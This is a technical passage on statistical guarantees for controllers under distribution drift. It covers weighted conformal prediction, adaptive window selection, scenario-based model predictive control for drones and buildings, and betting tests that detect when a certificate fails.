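where w̃_i is the weight of flight i after the division, and P_i and P_next are the distributions of flight i and the coming flight. The factor of 2 arises because exchanging an old flight with the coming one puts two flights in the wrong place.

If the weights fall by a factor γ per flight and the distribution moves by at most Δ per flight, the loss is at most 2Δ/(1−γ). For the drones, with γ = 0.999 and a target of 1%, the guarantee becomes 1.2%. With γ = 0.99, the coming flight alone would carry 1% of the weight, so the limit would have to cover every flight on record, and the weights would again have no effect on it.

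Like the expected 1.75% for the altitude band, this guarantee is an average over possible records. Scenario optimisation, as *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it, instead gives a guarantee for the data set in hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the typical difference between one limit's V and the average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N_eff. For the drones with γ = 0.999, N_eff is about 2,000 and the typical difference is roughly 0.2 percentage points.

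Barber and colleagues tested the method with a target of 90% coverage and γ = 0.99. They used a simulation in which the relation between inputs and outputs changed steadily over 2,000 steps, and two and a half years of Australian electricity data. One version of the method used weights only to set the prediction interval, and another also used them to fit the prediction model.

| Method | Coverage, simulated drift | Width | Coverage, electricity | Width |
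|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.8% | 3.73 | 85.2% | 0.565 |
| Weighted interval | 88.8% | 4.29 | 89.0% | 0.606 |
| Weighted interval and model | 90.7% | 3.45 | 89.3% | 0.527 |

Weighting the interval widened it, which restored most of the lost coverage. Weighting the model as well made the predictions more accurate, so the intervals were narrower than the originals. When the simulated data did not drift, the weights widened the intervals by only about 3%.

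The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. In the simulation, the distribution moves by about 0.0005 per step in total variation. At that rate, the theorem allows a coverage loss of up to 10 percentage points, so it guarantees only about 80% coverage where the weighted interval achieved 88.8%.

Engineers have begun to use the method in control. *Neural Barriers* (2026) applies it to errors in a learned model of forces that change over time. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) suggests choosing the weights to minimise the loss of coverage. This criterion is incomplete. Barber and colleagues note that setting the weights of all past data to zero removes the loss but makes the interval infinite, and they leave the best choice of weights open.

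Their bound also requires weights that do not depend on the data. An operator who gives more weight to past days whose weather resembled today's needs a different bound, based on distances that account for the choice of weights. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) points out that nobody can compute these distances from a single stream of data.

### Weights after a sudden change

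Suppose the company moves its depot and the operator does not notice that the winds are different. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) gives the share of a window that comes from before such a change: with d new flights in a window of s, it is 1 − d/s until d reaches s. The following worked calculation compares weights that all have an effective sample size of 5,000:

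| Flights since the move | Old share, window | Old share, exponential | Old share, triangular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 67% | 72% |
| 3,000 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 14% | 6% |
| 7,000 | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Exponential weights adapt fastest at first but take the longest to remove the old depot's influence. With a tolerance of 1%, even the last few per cent of weight on the old scenarios matters, because winds at the two sites may be completely different. If the operator knows the date of the move, a window containing only the scenarios recorded since then is still the best choice.

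Fast adaptation matters more when the aim is to recognise the current regime. *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes under Stochastic Switching* (2026) studies a process that switches between two states at random. By its measure, equal weights are worse than the best possible method by a factor of 2, and well-tuned exponential weights by a factor of at most about 1.39. The older half of an equal-weight window adds noise without helping to detect the switch.

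### Old data can still be useful for design

Data too old to certify a controller may still help to train it. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, give an example in which the best prediction rule stays the same while the noise around it grows. The average loss of every rule rises by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Under a bound based on Mohri and Muñoz Medina's discrepancy, the rise would count as drift, which would suggest discarding the old observations. But in a linear model with p coefficients, weighting all n observations equally gives an excess error of order p/n, the same as without drift.

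Brock and Nagler show that in linear regression, even when the best rule moves, the extra loss grows with the square of a small shift, while the discrepancy grows in proportion to the shift. An engineer who relies on the discrepancy may therefore train on too short a record.

For the drones, stronger random gusts could leave the best prediction of the path unchanged while making large deviations more common. The operator could then train the prediction model on several years of flights, but she would have to certify the controller on recent ones, because V rises with the gusts. Unlike the best prediction of the path, the right width for the altitude band changes with stronger gusts, so using old, calm flights would make the band too narrow.

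## What can be certified when the drift rate is unknown?

The best window and the best weights both depend on the drift rate, which the drone operator rarely knows. Her certificate is invalid if she assumes too low a rate, but assuming too high a rate makes her discard flights that could have helped.

She can certify past flights without knowing Δ. The clean-record calculation used Δ only to relate the past violation probabilities to the next flight's. A clean record of 5,257 flights therefore shows, with β = 0.000001, that the violation probability averaged at most 0.26% over those flights, however the wind changed between them. To certify the next flight, she has to infer the current violation probability from this average, and then the next flight's from the current one. Her data can help with the first step but not the second.

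### Letting the data choose the window

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) showed how to choose a window almost as well as someone who knows the drift, which Hanneke and Yang had posed as an open problem in 2019. The method compares the results from shorter and longer windows rather than estimating the drift, which is often impossible when each distribution supplies only one sample.

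Let S(r) be a limit on the sampling error of an average over r samples, high enough to hold for every candidate rule and every tested window at once with confidence 1 − β. It shrinks roughly like 1/√r. The steps are:

1. Start with r = 1.
2. Compute each candidate's average loss over the latest r samples and over the latest 2r, and find the largest difference between the two averages for any candidate.
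3. If this difference is at most 4S(r), double r and return to step 2.
4. If it is larger, or if the record is too short to double r, stop and use the latest r samples.

The proof tracks an error bound that is the sum of 21S(r) and the drift error. If the averages agree to within 4S(r), doubling r lowers 21S(r) by at least as much as it can raise the drift error. If they differ by more, sampling error accounts for at most 2S(r) of the difference and drift for the rest, so some distribution in the longer window is more than S(r) away from the current one. Any window at least that long would also include that distribution.

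Let D(r) be the largest discrepancy between the current distribution and any other in a window of r samples. With confidence 1 − β, the method estimates every candidate's loss to within a constant times the minimum of S(r) + D(r) over all window lengths r.

For rules with VC dimension d and drift of at most Δ per sample, testing several windows gives an excess loss of order (dΔ)^(1/3), as with known drift, plus a smaller term for the testing. If there is no drift, the error keeps shrinking as the record grows, whereas a method that fixes its window from an assumed Δ stops improving.

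The adaptive method can give a better guarantee than a method that is given the exact value of Δ. Suppose conditions alternate, so that consecutive distributions differ by Δ but none is further than Δ from the current one. With Δ = 0.001 and constants left out, a method designed for steady drift bounds the excess loss at about Δ^(1/3), or 0.1. The adaptive method's bound approaches 0.001 as the record grows. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that, for given limits on D(r), no method can improve on their rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

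Step 2 is easy for a fixed controller, because the operator only subtracts one failure rate from another. For a class of yes-or-no rules, the method flips the labels of the newest r samples and finds the rule with the fewest mistakes on all 2r samples. A rule that fits these labels well is right about the old samples and wrong about the new ones, so it reveals drift. One search is enough if the class contains the opposite of every rule. Otherwise, the method needs two. The search is practical for simple thresholds but very hard for many richer classes. In linear regression with bounded coefficients, step 2 becomes minimising a quadratic function over a ball, which has a known solution.

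Ma and colleagues note that the existing methods for unknown drift are not fast in general, because they all search for the rule with the fewest mistakes. Their own fast algorithm for flat boundaries needs Δ as an input.

### A violation rate that jumps

For a single fixed controller, *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives a more sensitive rule, which picks the window with the lowest score. Each score has two parts. The first is a limit on sampling error, based on how much the observed results vary. The second is the window's largest disagreement with any shorter window, after subtracting what sampling error could explain. With high probability, the rule's error is at most three times the smallest sum of actual drift and estimated sampling error for any window.

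Suppose the company moves its depot to the coast without telling the operator, and V jumps from 1% to 21%. She has results from 1,000 test flights a day for the last 64 days. The calculation below applies both rules with β = 0.0001, starts the doubling rule at one day, and assumes that the observed failure rates equal the true ones.

| Days since the move | Doubling rule: window | Estimated V | Rule of Han and colleagues: window | Estimated V |
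|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 days | 1.0% | 64 days | 1.0% |
| 1 | 64 days | 1.3% | 4 days | 6.0% |
| 4 | 64 days | 2.3% | 6 days | 14.3% |
| 8 | 64 days | 3.5% | 11 days | 15.5% |
| 13 | 16 days | 17.3% | 16 days | 17.3% |
| 16 | 16 days | 21.0% | 19 days | 17.8% |

On day 8, the doubling rule compares a failure rate of 21% over eight days with 11% over sixteen. The difference of 10 percentage points is below the threshold of 10.9, so the rule doubles the window. The later comparisons don't stop it either. On day 13, the 16-day and 32-day rates differ by 8.1 points, just above the threshold of 7.7, so the rule finally stops.

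The change was obvious from the log on the first day, when about 210 flights failed instead of the usual 10. The doubling rule does not detect it because its thresholds are set for the worst case, in which failures are as unpredictable as coin tosses. The theorem still holds on day 8, but only because its constants allow an error of 40 percentage points or more.

Even the better rule does not produce a certificate, because its guarantee is relative to the error of the best window, and that error depends on the unknown drift. The operator knows she has chosen a good window, but she cannot calculate how far V might be from her estimate.

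### Changing drift rates and newer methods

Hanneke and colleagues had already found an adaptive method for the case where a perfect rule exists at each moment and the distribution of conditions stays fixed, even if the drift rate changes arbitrarily over time. The method extends the window back as long as some candidate makes no more than a set number of mistakes on the labels, which is proportional to d up to logarithmic factors. Since the labels contain no noise, any more mistakes must come from changes in the correct rule. The resulting error has the same form as with known drift, up to a constant factor. But the constants are again impractical. For d = 10 and β = 0.0001, the method allows at least 9,700 mistakes in a window of 3,200 samples, so it could never reject that window.

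*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the window with wavelets, which describe a record by its overall average and the differences between neighbouring stretches. The method shrinks these differences and sets the small ones to zero, treating them as noise. With the simplest wavelets, it matches the guarantee of Mazzetto and Upfal up to a logarithmic factor. It also searches for the best rule only once, whereas the doubling rule requires a number of searches that grows with the logarithm of the record length.

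In a simulation with a smoothly oscillating signal and little noise, the doubling rule had a mean squared error of 0.511, compared with 0.068 for the simplest wavelets and 0.007 for smoother ones. The doubling rule's error hardly changed when the noise was five times larger, so its thresholds were probably too wide for it to shorten the window, as in the drone example. When the signal jumped at random between 0 and 1 and the noise level was unknown, the methods performed about equally well.

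Baby and colleagues also used the methods to choose between models of apartment prices in Dubai. With 1% of the data available for comparing models, the simplest wavelets gave an error of 0.0722, compared with 0.0790 for the rule of Han and colleagues. With 5% available, the rule had the lower error, 0.0719 compared with 0.0736 for the wavelets.

Another improvement is to estimate the sampling error from the data instead of assuming the worst case. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) does this for conditions that fall into separate classes, such as calm, breezy and stormy winds.

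Two papers extend the idea of comparing windows to other problems. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) studies forecasters who learn each outcome after predicting its probability. Its method combines doubling with tests for change, and adapts to both the amount of change and the number of stable periods with only logarithmic overhead. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) studies drift that repeats with an unknown period. Its monitor learns the shortest safe window from a list of lengths, each double the last, but the proof assumes that the longest window covers a full period, which would be a year for seasonal winds.

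### The unobserved step

However much these methods are refined, they will still need an assumption about the next flight. Suppose that the network that fails on one stormy flight in ten and never in other weather was recorded only on flights with summer winds, 5% of which had storms. If the next flight also has summer winds, V is 0.5%. If a storm front has just arrived and the next flight is certain to be stormy, V is 10%. The records have the same distribution in both cases, so no method can use them to determine which value of V is correct.

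A method that certifies V ≤ 1% from these records must do so equally often in both worlds. If it issues the certificate 99% of the time in the first world, it also does so 99% of the time in the second, where the certificate is false. A method that is valid in both worlds with β = 0.0001 can therefore issue this certificate with probability at most 0.0001, even if the weather never changes.

*Don't Look Back in Anger* gives a similar example in Wasserstein distance. Every past observation has the same value, and the next-period distribution lies some distance away. However the observations are weighted, all the weight falls on that one value, so a ball centered there contains the next-period distribution only if its radius is at least that distance.

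The adaptive guarantees deal with this step in different ways. The theorems of Mazzetto and Upfal and of Han and colleagues cover only the current distribution, from which the latest sample came. The error bound of Hanneke and colleagues covers the next sample but includes the size of the last, unobserved change. Under steady drift this change is tiny. If the operator is right that the wind distribution moves by at most 0.000001 per flight, the last step adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to V.

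She cannot always justify this by pointing to small steps in the past, because past drift can also be invisible. Suppose every flight has a violation probability of one half. Or suppose a fair coin toss before each flight sets its violation probability to either 0 or 1. The second case has the largest possible jumps, yet the record of passes and failures has the same distribution in both. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that drift is usually undetectable from the data alone, since each sample may come from its own distribution. A run of similar results shows at most that the average violation probability has been stable.

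### Where a drift bound can come from

Knowledge of the physical process gives the strongest basis for a bound on drift. *Don't Look Back in Anger* derives one for its newsvendor experiment. If the probability that a customer buys an item changes by at most 0.01 per period, the demand distribution for that item moves by at most about 14.5 units in order-2 Wasserstein distance. A guarantee that uses such a bound is fully formal as long as the model of the process is correct.

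Maintenance records can serve the same purpose for the drones. Suppose bench tests show that worn rotors never let the wind push a drone more than 20 cm further than new ones, and the records show that mechanics replace every rotor on time. If the operator counts every test flight in which the wind pushes the drone more than 2.8 metres as a violation, her certificate for the three-metre limit covers rotor wear without a drift rate. She still needs a bound on changes in the wind, and she can rarely derive a tight one from physics.

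Earlier seasons can supply that limit, but with much less confidence. If the wind's drift this autumn is interchangeable with its drift in n earlier autumns, the probability that it exceeds the largest of them is at most 1/(n+1), or about 9% for ten autumns. To reduce this to 0.0001, she would need 9,999 autumns. The bound also assumes that she can measure the earlier drift accurately and that the climate isn't changing.

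*Don't Look Back in Anger* states that its guarantees do not apply directly when a drift bound holds only with high probability. If the flights are independent once the season's distributions are fixed, the operator can still obtain a guarantee by adding the drift bound's chance of error to that of the scenario guarantee. Her certificate is then formal but weak, with a total β of just over 9%, almost all of it from the drift bound.

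The third option, tuning the drift rate on past decisions as in the newsvendor experiment, gives no formal guarantee, because a value that worked in the past may be too small now. Some forms of tuning do have theorems. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) chooses a window by testing prediction intervals on held-out data, and proves that the chosen window performs about as well as the best one. The proof still needs an assumption about the next step, because it relies on local stationarity, meaning that the distribution changes smoothly and slowly.

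The operator can safely tune the window length if she takes Δ from another source. She lists several lengths in advance, divides β equally among them, and picks the one with the lowest bound. With seven windows, a total β of 0.000001 and Δ = 0.000001, this raises the lowest level she can certify only from 0.53% to 0.56%, provided one of the windows is close to the best length. She cannot tune Δ in the same way, because the smallest value would always give the lowest bound.

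## What is guaranteed when a controller solves a new scenario problem at every step?

So far the operator has certified one design, such as the neural network or the altitude band, and then used it for many flights. Some controllers have no finished design to certify because they solve a new optimisation problem at every time step. A guarantee for each of these problems does not automatically extend to the whole flight. Solving again accounts for drift only if the new scenarios come from an up-to-date source.

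Model predictive control is the standard method of this kind. The controller measures the drone's position and speed, plans the rotor speeds for a fixed number of steps ahead (the horizon), and applies only the first step of the plan. It then measures again and replans. If the horizon is 20 steps and the drone has four rotors, each plan has 80 decision variables.

In the scenario version, the controller draws K scenarios at every step. Each scenario is now a sequence of gusts over the 20-step horizon instead of the wind record of a flight. The controller predicts the drone's path under each sequence and chooses the plan with the lowest objective value that keeps the drone within its limits on all K paths. With a linear model and convex limits, this is a convex program, so the classical bound applies to each plan. For 80 variables, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.0001, the bound requires more than 1,100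 gust sequences at every step.

### Keeping the old plan unless the new one is better

In *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization*, Calafiore and Fagiano (2012) gave a scheme with a guarantee for the controlled system as well as for each plan. They consider linear systems in which both the disturbances and some fixed parameters, such as a drone's mass, are uncertain. The aim is to steer the system into a target region where a simple feedback rule can safely keep it. Each plan consists of corrections to that rule.

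The cost of a plan is its worst cost over all the scenarios, which adds up the distances from the target region and the sizes of the corrections. A slack variable, with a heavy penalty, widens the limits if no plan can satisfy them in every scenario. The program therefore always has a solution, and the slack shows by how much the limits had to give way. At each step, the controller does the following:

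1. Measure the state and move the old plan forward by one step.
2. Draw new scenarios and compute a new plan.
3. Adopt the new plan if its worst-case cost is lower than the previous cost by a required amount, which is proportional to the system's last distance from the target region. Otherwise keep the old plan.
4. Apply the first input and return to step 1.

Calafiore and Fagiano prove two results, both subject to the slack and to the tiny probability β that the samples are unrepresentative. First, the system stays within its limits at each step with probability at least p, a level the engineer chooses. Second, either the state converges to the target region, or from some time on the controller follows a single plan that reaches the region within the horizon with probability at least p.

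The first result is weaker than it looks when the controller keeps an old plan, because p refers to the time when the controller computed that plan. If a strong gust has since pushed the drone towards a limit, the chance of staying within the limits at the next step, given its current position, could be far below p.

The example has one input and a horizon of 10, which gives 12 decision variables including the worst-case cost and the slack. With β = 10^−9, p = 0.95 requires 890 scenarios. The guarantee was very cautious in the 100,000 simulations of each setting. With 22 scenarios, p is 0.05, but 92.1% of the simulations met all the constraints. When the system followed its first plan without replanning, 88.5% did.

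### A guarantee for the average

In some applications, occasional violations are acceptable as long as they are rare overall. For instance, an office may be slightly too warm for a few hours a year. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues, 2013) therefore bounds the expected share of time steps at which the system violates its limits. This takes far fewer scenarios.

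The first is that the controller applies only the first input of each plan, so only the limits on the next state matter for this share. Schildbach and colleagues use a constraint's support rank to measure how strongly it restricts the plan. The support rank is the number of decision variables minus the number of independent directions in which the plan can change without affecting the constraint in any scenario.

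Suppose the drone must stay above a minimum height and on one side of a building. Only four of the 80 variables affect its next position, because the others are rotor speeds for later steps. If gusts add to the drone's motion, the constraints depend on only two combinations of these four variables, one for height and one for sideways position. The constraints don't restrict the other 78 directions, so the rank is 2. A longer horizon adds variables but doesn't change the rank. Even if the drone's response to its rotors is uncertain, the rank for the next step cannot exceed the number of inputs, which is four here.

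The second reason is that an average does not require high confidence at each step. The argument that gave an expected violation probability of 1.75% for the altitude band works here too. The rank replaces the number of variables d, because it limits how many scenarios can be support constraints for the next step. The expected violation probability is therefore at most

rank/(K + 1).

The engineer needs this to be at most ε. With rank 2 and ε = 0.1, K = 19 is enough, compared with K = 113 for a certificate with β = 0.0001 at one step.

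This bound holds from any current state if the controller draws new scenarios at each step. Earlier gusts and plans may have brought the drone close to a limit, but the expected violation probability at the next step is still at most ε. Expectations add even when the steps depend on one another, so the expected share of steps with a violation is also at most ε over any number of steps. Schildbach and colleagues also prove that the long-run violation frequency is at most ε with probability one. Both results assume that every scenario program has a solution and that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed over time.

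They tested the method over 10,000 steps on a system with two states, each with a lower limit. With 19 scenarios per step and an allowed violation rate of 10%, the system violated its limits at 9.87% of the steps. They report that earlier methods used about 400 scenarios and violated the limits at about 0.05% of the steps. The 0.05% is probably a misprint, because the rank formula gives 0.5% for 400 scenarios and agrees with their other comparison, 0.2% for 900 scenarios.

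### How bad a single step can be

An average of 10% allows some plans to be much riskier. Schildbach and colleagues also bound the distribution of V at a single step, with the classical formula but with the rank in place of d. A worked calculation for rank 2 compares three sample sizes:

| Scenarios per step | Expected V, at most | Chance that V exceeds 10%, at most | Bound on V with 99.99% confidence |
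|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 10% | 42% | 47% |
| 38 | 5.1% | 9.5% | 27% |
| 113 | 1.75% | 0.0092% | 10% |

With 19 scenarios, up to 42% of the plans may have a violation probability above the tolerance, and about 1% may have one above 30%. The controller happened to draw only mild gusts when it made these plans.

An engineer can reduce this variation by drawing more scenarios and discarding the most restrictive ones. Schildbach and colleagues drew 1,295 scenarios per step and removed 100. The average violation rate was 8.06%, still close to the limit, while the standard deviation of the cost fell from 0.54 to 0.42. Their bound then limits V at a single step to at most 12% with more than 99.99% confidence, compared with 47% for 19 scenarios. But the controller has to solve a larger program and choose which scenarios to remove, which may take too long on a small drone.

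Limiting the average violation probability also does not ensure that a whole flight is likely to be free of violations. If the violation probability is 10% at each of 100 steps, almost every flight will contain a violation. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) instead bounds the probability of any violation over a long but finite period. It uses complete disturbance records that are independent of one another, though the disturbances within a record may be correlated. For the drones, a scenario would again be the wind during a whole flight.

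### New samples from an old distribution

Scenarios drawn anew at every step are only as current as the model they come from. If the drone's software draws gusts from a model fitted to summer weather, it will still draw summer gusts in autumn.

By the ageing bound, the expected violation probability at each step is then at most rank/(K + 1) plus the total variation distance between the sampled and actual distributions. The expected share of violations is at most ε plus the average of that distance over the flight. The controller's age does not matter, because the controller has no fixed design.

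For example, suppose a plan fails exactly when the next gust is stormy and none of the 19 sampled gusts was. In summer, when 5% of gusts are stormy, the plan fails at 1.9% of steps. In autumn, when 12% are stormy, it fails at 4.5% of steps if the controller still samples from the summer model, but at only 1.1% if it samples from the autumn distribution. With up-to-date samples, the plan fails less often in autumn than in summer because the controller is more likely to sample a stormy gust and prepare for it.

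A fitted model helps only if someone keeps it up to date. *Learning-enabled Acceleration of Scenario-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) fits a statistical model with a repeating 24-hour pattern to electricity demand and solar power, uses it to generate a set of week-long scenarios, and picks some at random at each control step. The scenarios include the change from day to night, but they would not include a change of season until the engineer refitted the model.

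Another method allows for distributions near the estimated one. *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (2026) does this for disturbances that vary over time, using a Wasserstein ball and only bounds on the mean and variance. These bounds have the same role as the drift rate in earlier guarantees, and the engineer must justify them in the same way.

The controller could also use a window of recent records, with no model at all. A worked calculation extends the average guarantee to this case, using Barber and colleagues' exchange argument. With K equally weighted records and drift of at most Δ per record, the expected violation probability is at most

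rank/(K + 1) + ΔK.

For rank 2, the best window has about √(2/Δ) records. With Δ = 0.00125, a window of 39 records keeps the bound just below 10%. At the same drift rate, the clean-record bound with β = 0.0001 could not certify a level below 15%, even for a fixed controller with no failures. An average guarantee tolerates faster drift because it needs fewer records. However, the exchange argument also requires the program to stay the same when two gusts are swapped, and this is often untrue in a moving system.

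### Records that have shaped the current state

The gusts of the last minute have pushed the drone to where it is now. Given its position, those gusts are no longer a random sample, so the average guarantee can fail even if the environment doesn't drift.

As an extreme example, suppose gusts come from 100 directions with equal probability, and the last 19 have pushed the drone to a spot where only gusts from new directions are dangerous. Those 19 gusts are harmless there, so the plan leaves no margin. The next gust comes from a new direction with probability at least 81%, but the formula for rank 2 gives an expected violation probability of at most 10%.

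In some simple cases, the dependence does not weaken the guarantee. If the only limit is a minimum height and gusts simply add to the drone's motion, any acceptable plan leaves room for the strongest recorded downdraught. A violation then requires the next downdraught to be stronger than all K recorded ones, which has probability at most 1/(K + 1) if the gusts are interchangeable. This bound holds wherever the earlier gusts have left the drone. The drift term ΔK also remains valid, because the exchange involves only the gusts. With several limits, or rotors that respond differently at different speeds, the operator would do better to use gusts recorded by other drones.

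Calafiore and Fagiano's uncertain parameters raise a similar problem. A drone that has sunk lower than expected is probably carrying a heavy parcel. If the controller keeps drawing the parcel's mass from the distribution for the whole fleet, most of the masses it draws will be too low. To avoid this, the controller would have to update that distribution with data from the flight.

### Choosing the number of scenarios during operation

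Large scenario programs can take too long to solve at every step. In *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, Calafiore suggests solving a small one, testing the solution on separate scenarios, and starting again with new samples if it fails. With an ideal test, each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability. For rank 2 and ε = 0.1, 19 scenarios give an acceptable plan with probability at least 58%, so the controller needs at most 1.7 attempts on average. Using fewer scenarios makes each program easier to solve but raises the expected number of attempts.

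V usually can't be computed exactly, so the practical version accepts a solution if its failure rate on a finite test sample is low enough. The test needs many additional samples, but checking a plan is much faster than optimising one, and the checks can run in parallel. The theory assumes a fixed distribution, so if the design and test scenarios come from the same outdated model, a plan can pass the test and still be unsafe in the current weather. Testing on recent records would be better, with an allowance for drift in those records.

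Berger and Jungers learn how many scenarios to use from the sample sizes and violation probabilities of earlier steps. They first estimate the problem's complexity, the number of scenarios that determine the solution, by finding the value that best fits this data. They then calculate the smallest sample size that should keep V below ε in at least 90% of the steps. For a complexity of 2 and ε = 0.1, that size is 38 scenarios (the middle row of the table above).

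If the complexity is fixed, the estimate provably converges to it and the sample size provably ends up staying within one sample of the best value. The method can fail when the complexity varies widely. In one test with 400 decision variables, the sample size did not settle, and V was below 10% in fewer than 90% of the steps.

Berger and Jungers tested the method on path planning with swaying obstacles, giving more weight to recent results. The sample size changed as the obstacles moved, but no theorem covers this case. The simulation drew each step's scenarios from the obstacles' current positions and calculated V exactly, so the test shows that the method can adapt to a changing problem, but not that it works with outdated scenarios. In other tests, where they had to estimate V, they used 10,000 extra samples per solution, far more than a drone could collect between two steps.

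### Scenarios from the controller's own errors

A controller can also take its scenarios from its recent prediction errors. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) does this for a method that predicts a system's behaviour by combining stretches of recorded inputs and outputs, without building a model. After each step, the controller stores the difference between the predicted and measured outputs in a buffer. These errors include sensor noise and faults in the prediction as well as outside disturbances. To make a scenario, the controller draws an error from the buffer for each step of the horizon and adds these errors to its prediction.

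Successive errors may be correlated because each one affects the controller's later actions. Zieglmeier and colleagues assume that errors more than M steps apart are independent, and keep only every (M+1)-th error. They kept every third error for a simulated water tank. For a simulated Boeing 747, they found no clear correlation and kept every error, although uncorrelated errors can still depend on one another.

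Their theorem bounds the probability that an error drawn from the buffer pushes the predicted output outside its limits. It does not directly bound that probability for the next real error, so the guarantee is useful only if the buffer still represents current conditions. The theorem requires 19,497 scenarios for the Boeing, because the program has 961 decision variables, but Zieglmeier and colleagues used only 50. Support rank helps explain why 50 worked. The next step's limits apply to only two outputs, speed and climb rate, so the rank is at most 2. With 50 independent scenarios, the expected violation probability under the buffer's distribution is at most 2/51, or 3.9%.

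In 200 steps close to the limits, the controller had no violations, compared with 82 for the same method without scenarios. But it followed its targets less closely, since it had to stay further from the limits.

An adaptive version replaces the oldest error in the buffer with the newest. Zieglmeier and colleagues tested it with sensor noise that first decreased and later increased, followed by a steady wind disturbance. The controller had 11 violations, compared with 97 without scenarios. Violations became more frequent after the noise increased, until enough new errors had entered the buffer.

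The buffer held 50 errors and the controller used 25 scenarios. One step after a change, there is a 60% chance that all 25 errors drawn for the next step predate the change. After ten steps, this chance is only 0.4%, although four fifths of the buffer still predates the change. A smaller buffer would adapt faster but represent steady conditions less well. Zieglmeier and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply to the adaptive version, because the errors no longer have a fixed distribution.

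### Heating and cooling real buildings

Buildings suit this kind of control because weather forecasts are available and brief discomfort is acceptable. In *Scenario-Based MPC for Energy-Efficient Building Climate Control under Weather and Occupancy Uncertainty*, Zhang, Schildbach and colleagues (2013) simulated buildings using real forecasts, weather measurements and data from motion sensors in eight offices. They fitted a model of the forecast errors to data from 2006 and tested the controller on data from 2007. For occupancy, they drew the scenarios from four of the offices and tested on the other four.

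The forecast already contains most of the change from winter to summer, so the scenarios only have to represent the forecast's errors. These errors may stay similar for longer than the weather does. The controller also used the latest measured error to correct the rest of the forecast, which accounts for some of the dependence between successive hours.

Four or fewer scenarios per step were enough to keep discomfort within the allowed 70 kelvin-hours a year (each hour outside the comfort range multiplied by the number of degrees outside it), which corresponded to violations about 5% of the time. The theory that Zhang and colleagues used would have required 4,799 scenarios, and even the rank formula requires at least 19. The room was probably far from its temperature limits much of the time, when almost any plan is safe. The result is encouraging, but one test year gives little evidence about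 slower changes, such as new tenants or a warming climate.

*A Scenario-based Predictive Control Approach to Building HVAC Management Systems*, by Parisio, Molinari and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm, presents a controller that learns the statistics of forecast errors and occupancy from data. *Implementation of a Scenario-based MPC for HVAC Systems*, by Parisio, Varagnolo and colleagues (2014), reports a later experiment with such a controller in a laboratory room of about 80 square metres. Every ten minutes, the controller drew new scenarios for the next eight hours and replanned the heating and ventilation.

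On days with many people in the room, the temperature rose above the upper limit of 22 °C in every test, because the cooling system was too weak. The program still had a solution because, like Calafiore and Fagiano's, it could widen its limits. The scenario guarantee then covers only the widened limits. With more or newer scenarios, the controller could have predicted the heat earlier, but the cooling system would still have been too weak.

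## How can monitoring show that a certificate no longer holds?

The certificate for the drone operator's fixed network depends on a drift rate that she may have set too low. The drone records how far it strayed from its path on each flight, and a monitor uses these records to test whether V has risen above the tolerance ε. The monitor should rarely raise a false alarm, however long she runs it.

Repeating an ordinary test raises the chance of a false alarm. If she tests each day's flights separately with a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 days is 63%. Retesting the whole record as it grows has the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard test set to a 10% false-alarm rate. The rate stayed within 10% when they ran the test once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of simulations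 with a false alarm soon passed 10%.

### Betting against the certificate

A betting test remains valid however often the operator looks at it. She starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets, before each flight, that V is above the tolerance. If ε is 1% and she tunes the bet to a V of 2%, the test works as follows:

1. After a violation, multiply the wealth by 0.02/0.01, or 2.
2. After a flight without a violation, multiply it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99.
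3. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/a, where a is the false-alarm probability she accepts. For a = 0.001, this is 1,000.

A bet tuned to a violation rate q multiplies the bettor's money by q/ε after a violation and by (1−q)/(1−ε) otherwise. With ε = 1% and q = 2%, the bet is fair if V is exactly 1%, because the average factor is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. If V is lower, the bettor loses money on average.

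Ville's inequality, which *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) traces to Ville's 1939 work, states that the wealth from such bets ever reaches 1/a with probability at most a. To see why, suppose she stops betting as soon as she has 1,000. Fair or losing bets cannot raise her expected wealth above 1, whatever her stopping rule, but reaching 1,000 with a probability above 0.001 would do so.

She may also change the bet from flight to flight, as long as she sets it before she knows the outcome. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats risk monitoring as this kind of betting, and uses it to monitor the error rate of outlier detectors and how often prediction sets miss the true answer.

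### How long the alarm takes

If the bet is tuned to the true V, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by V ln(V/ε) + (1−V) ln((1−V)/(1−ε)) per flight. Dividing ln(1/a) by this growth gives the approximate average delay. A worked calculation for ε = 1% and a = 0.001 gives:

| V after the rise | Flights until the alarm | Violations by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 141,000 | 1,550 |
| 1.2% | 36,400 | 437 |
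| 2% | 1,765 | 35 |
| 5% | 167 | 8 |

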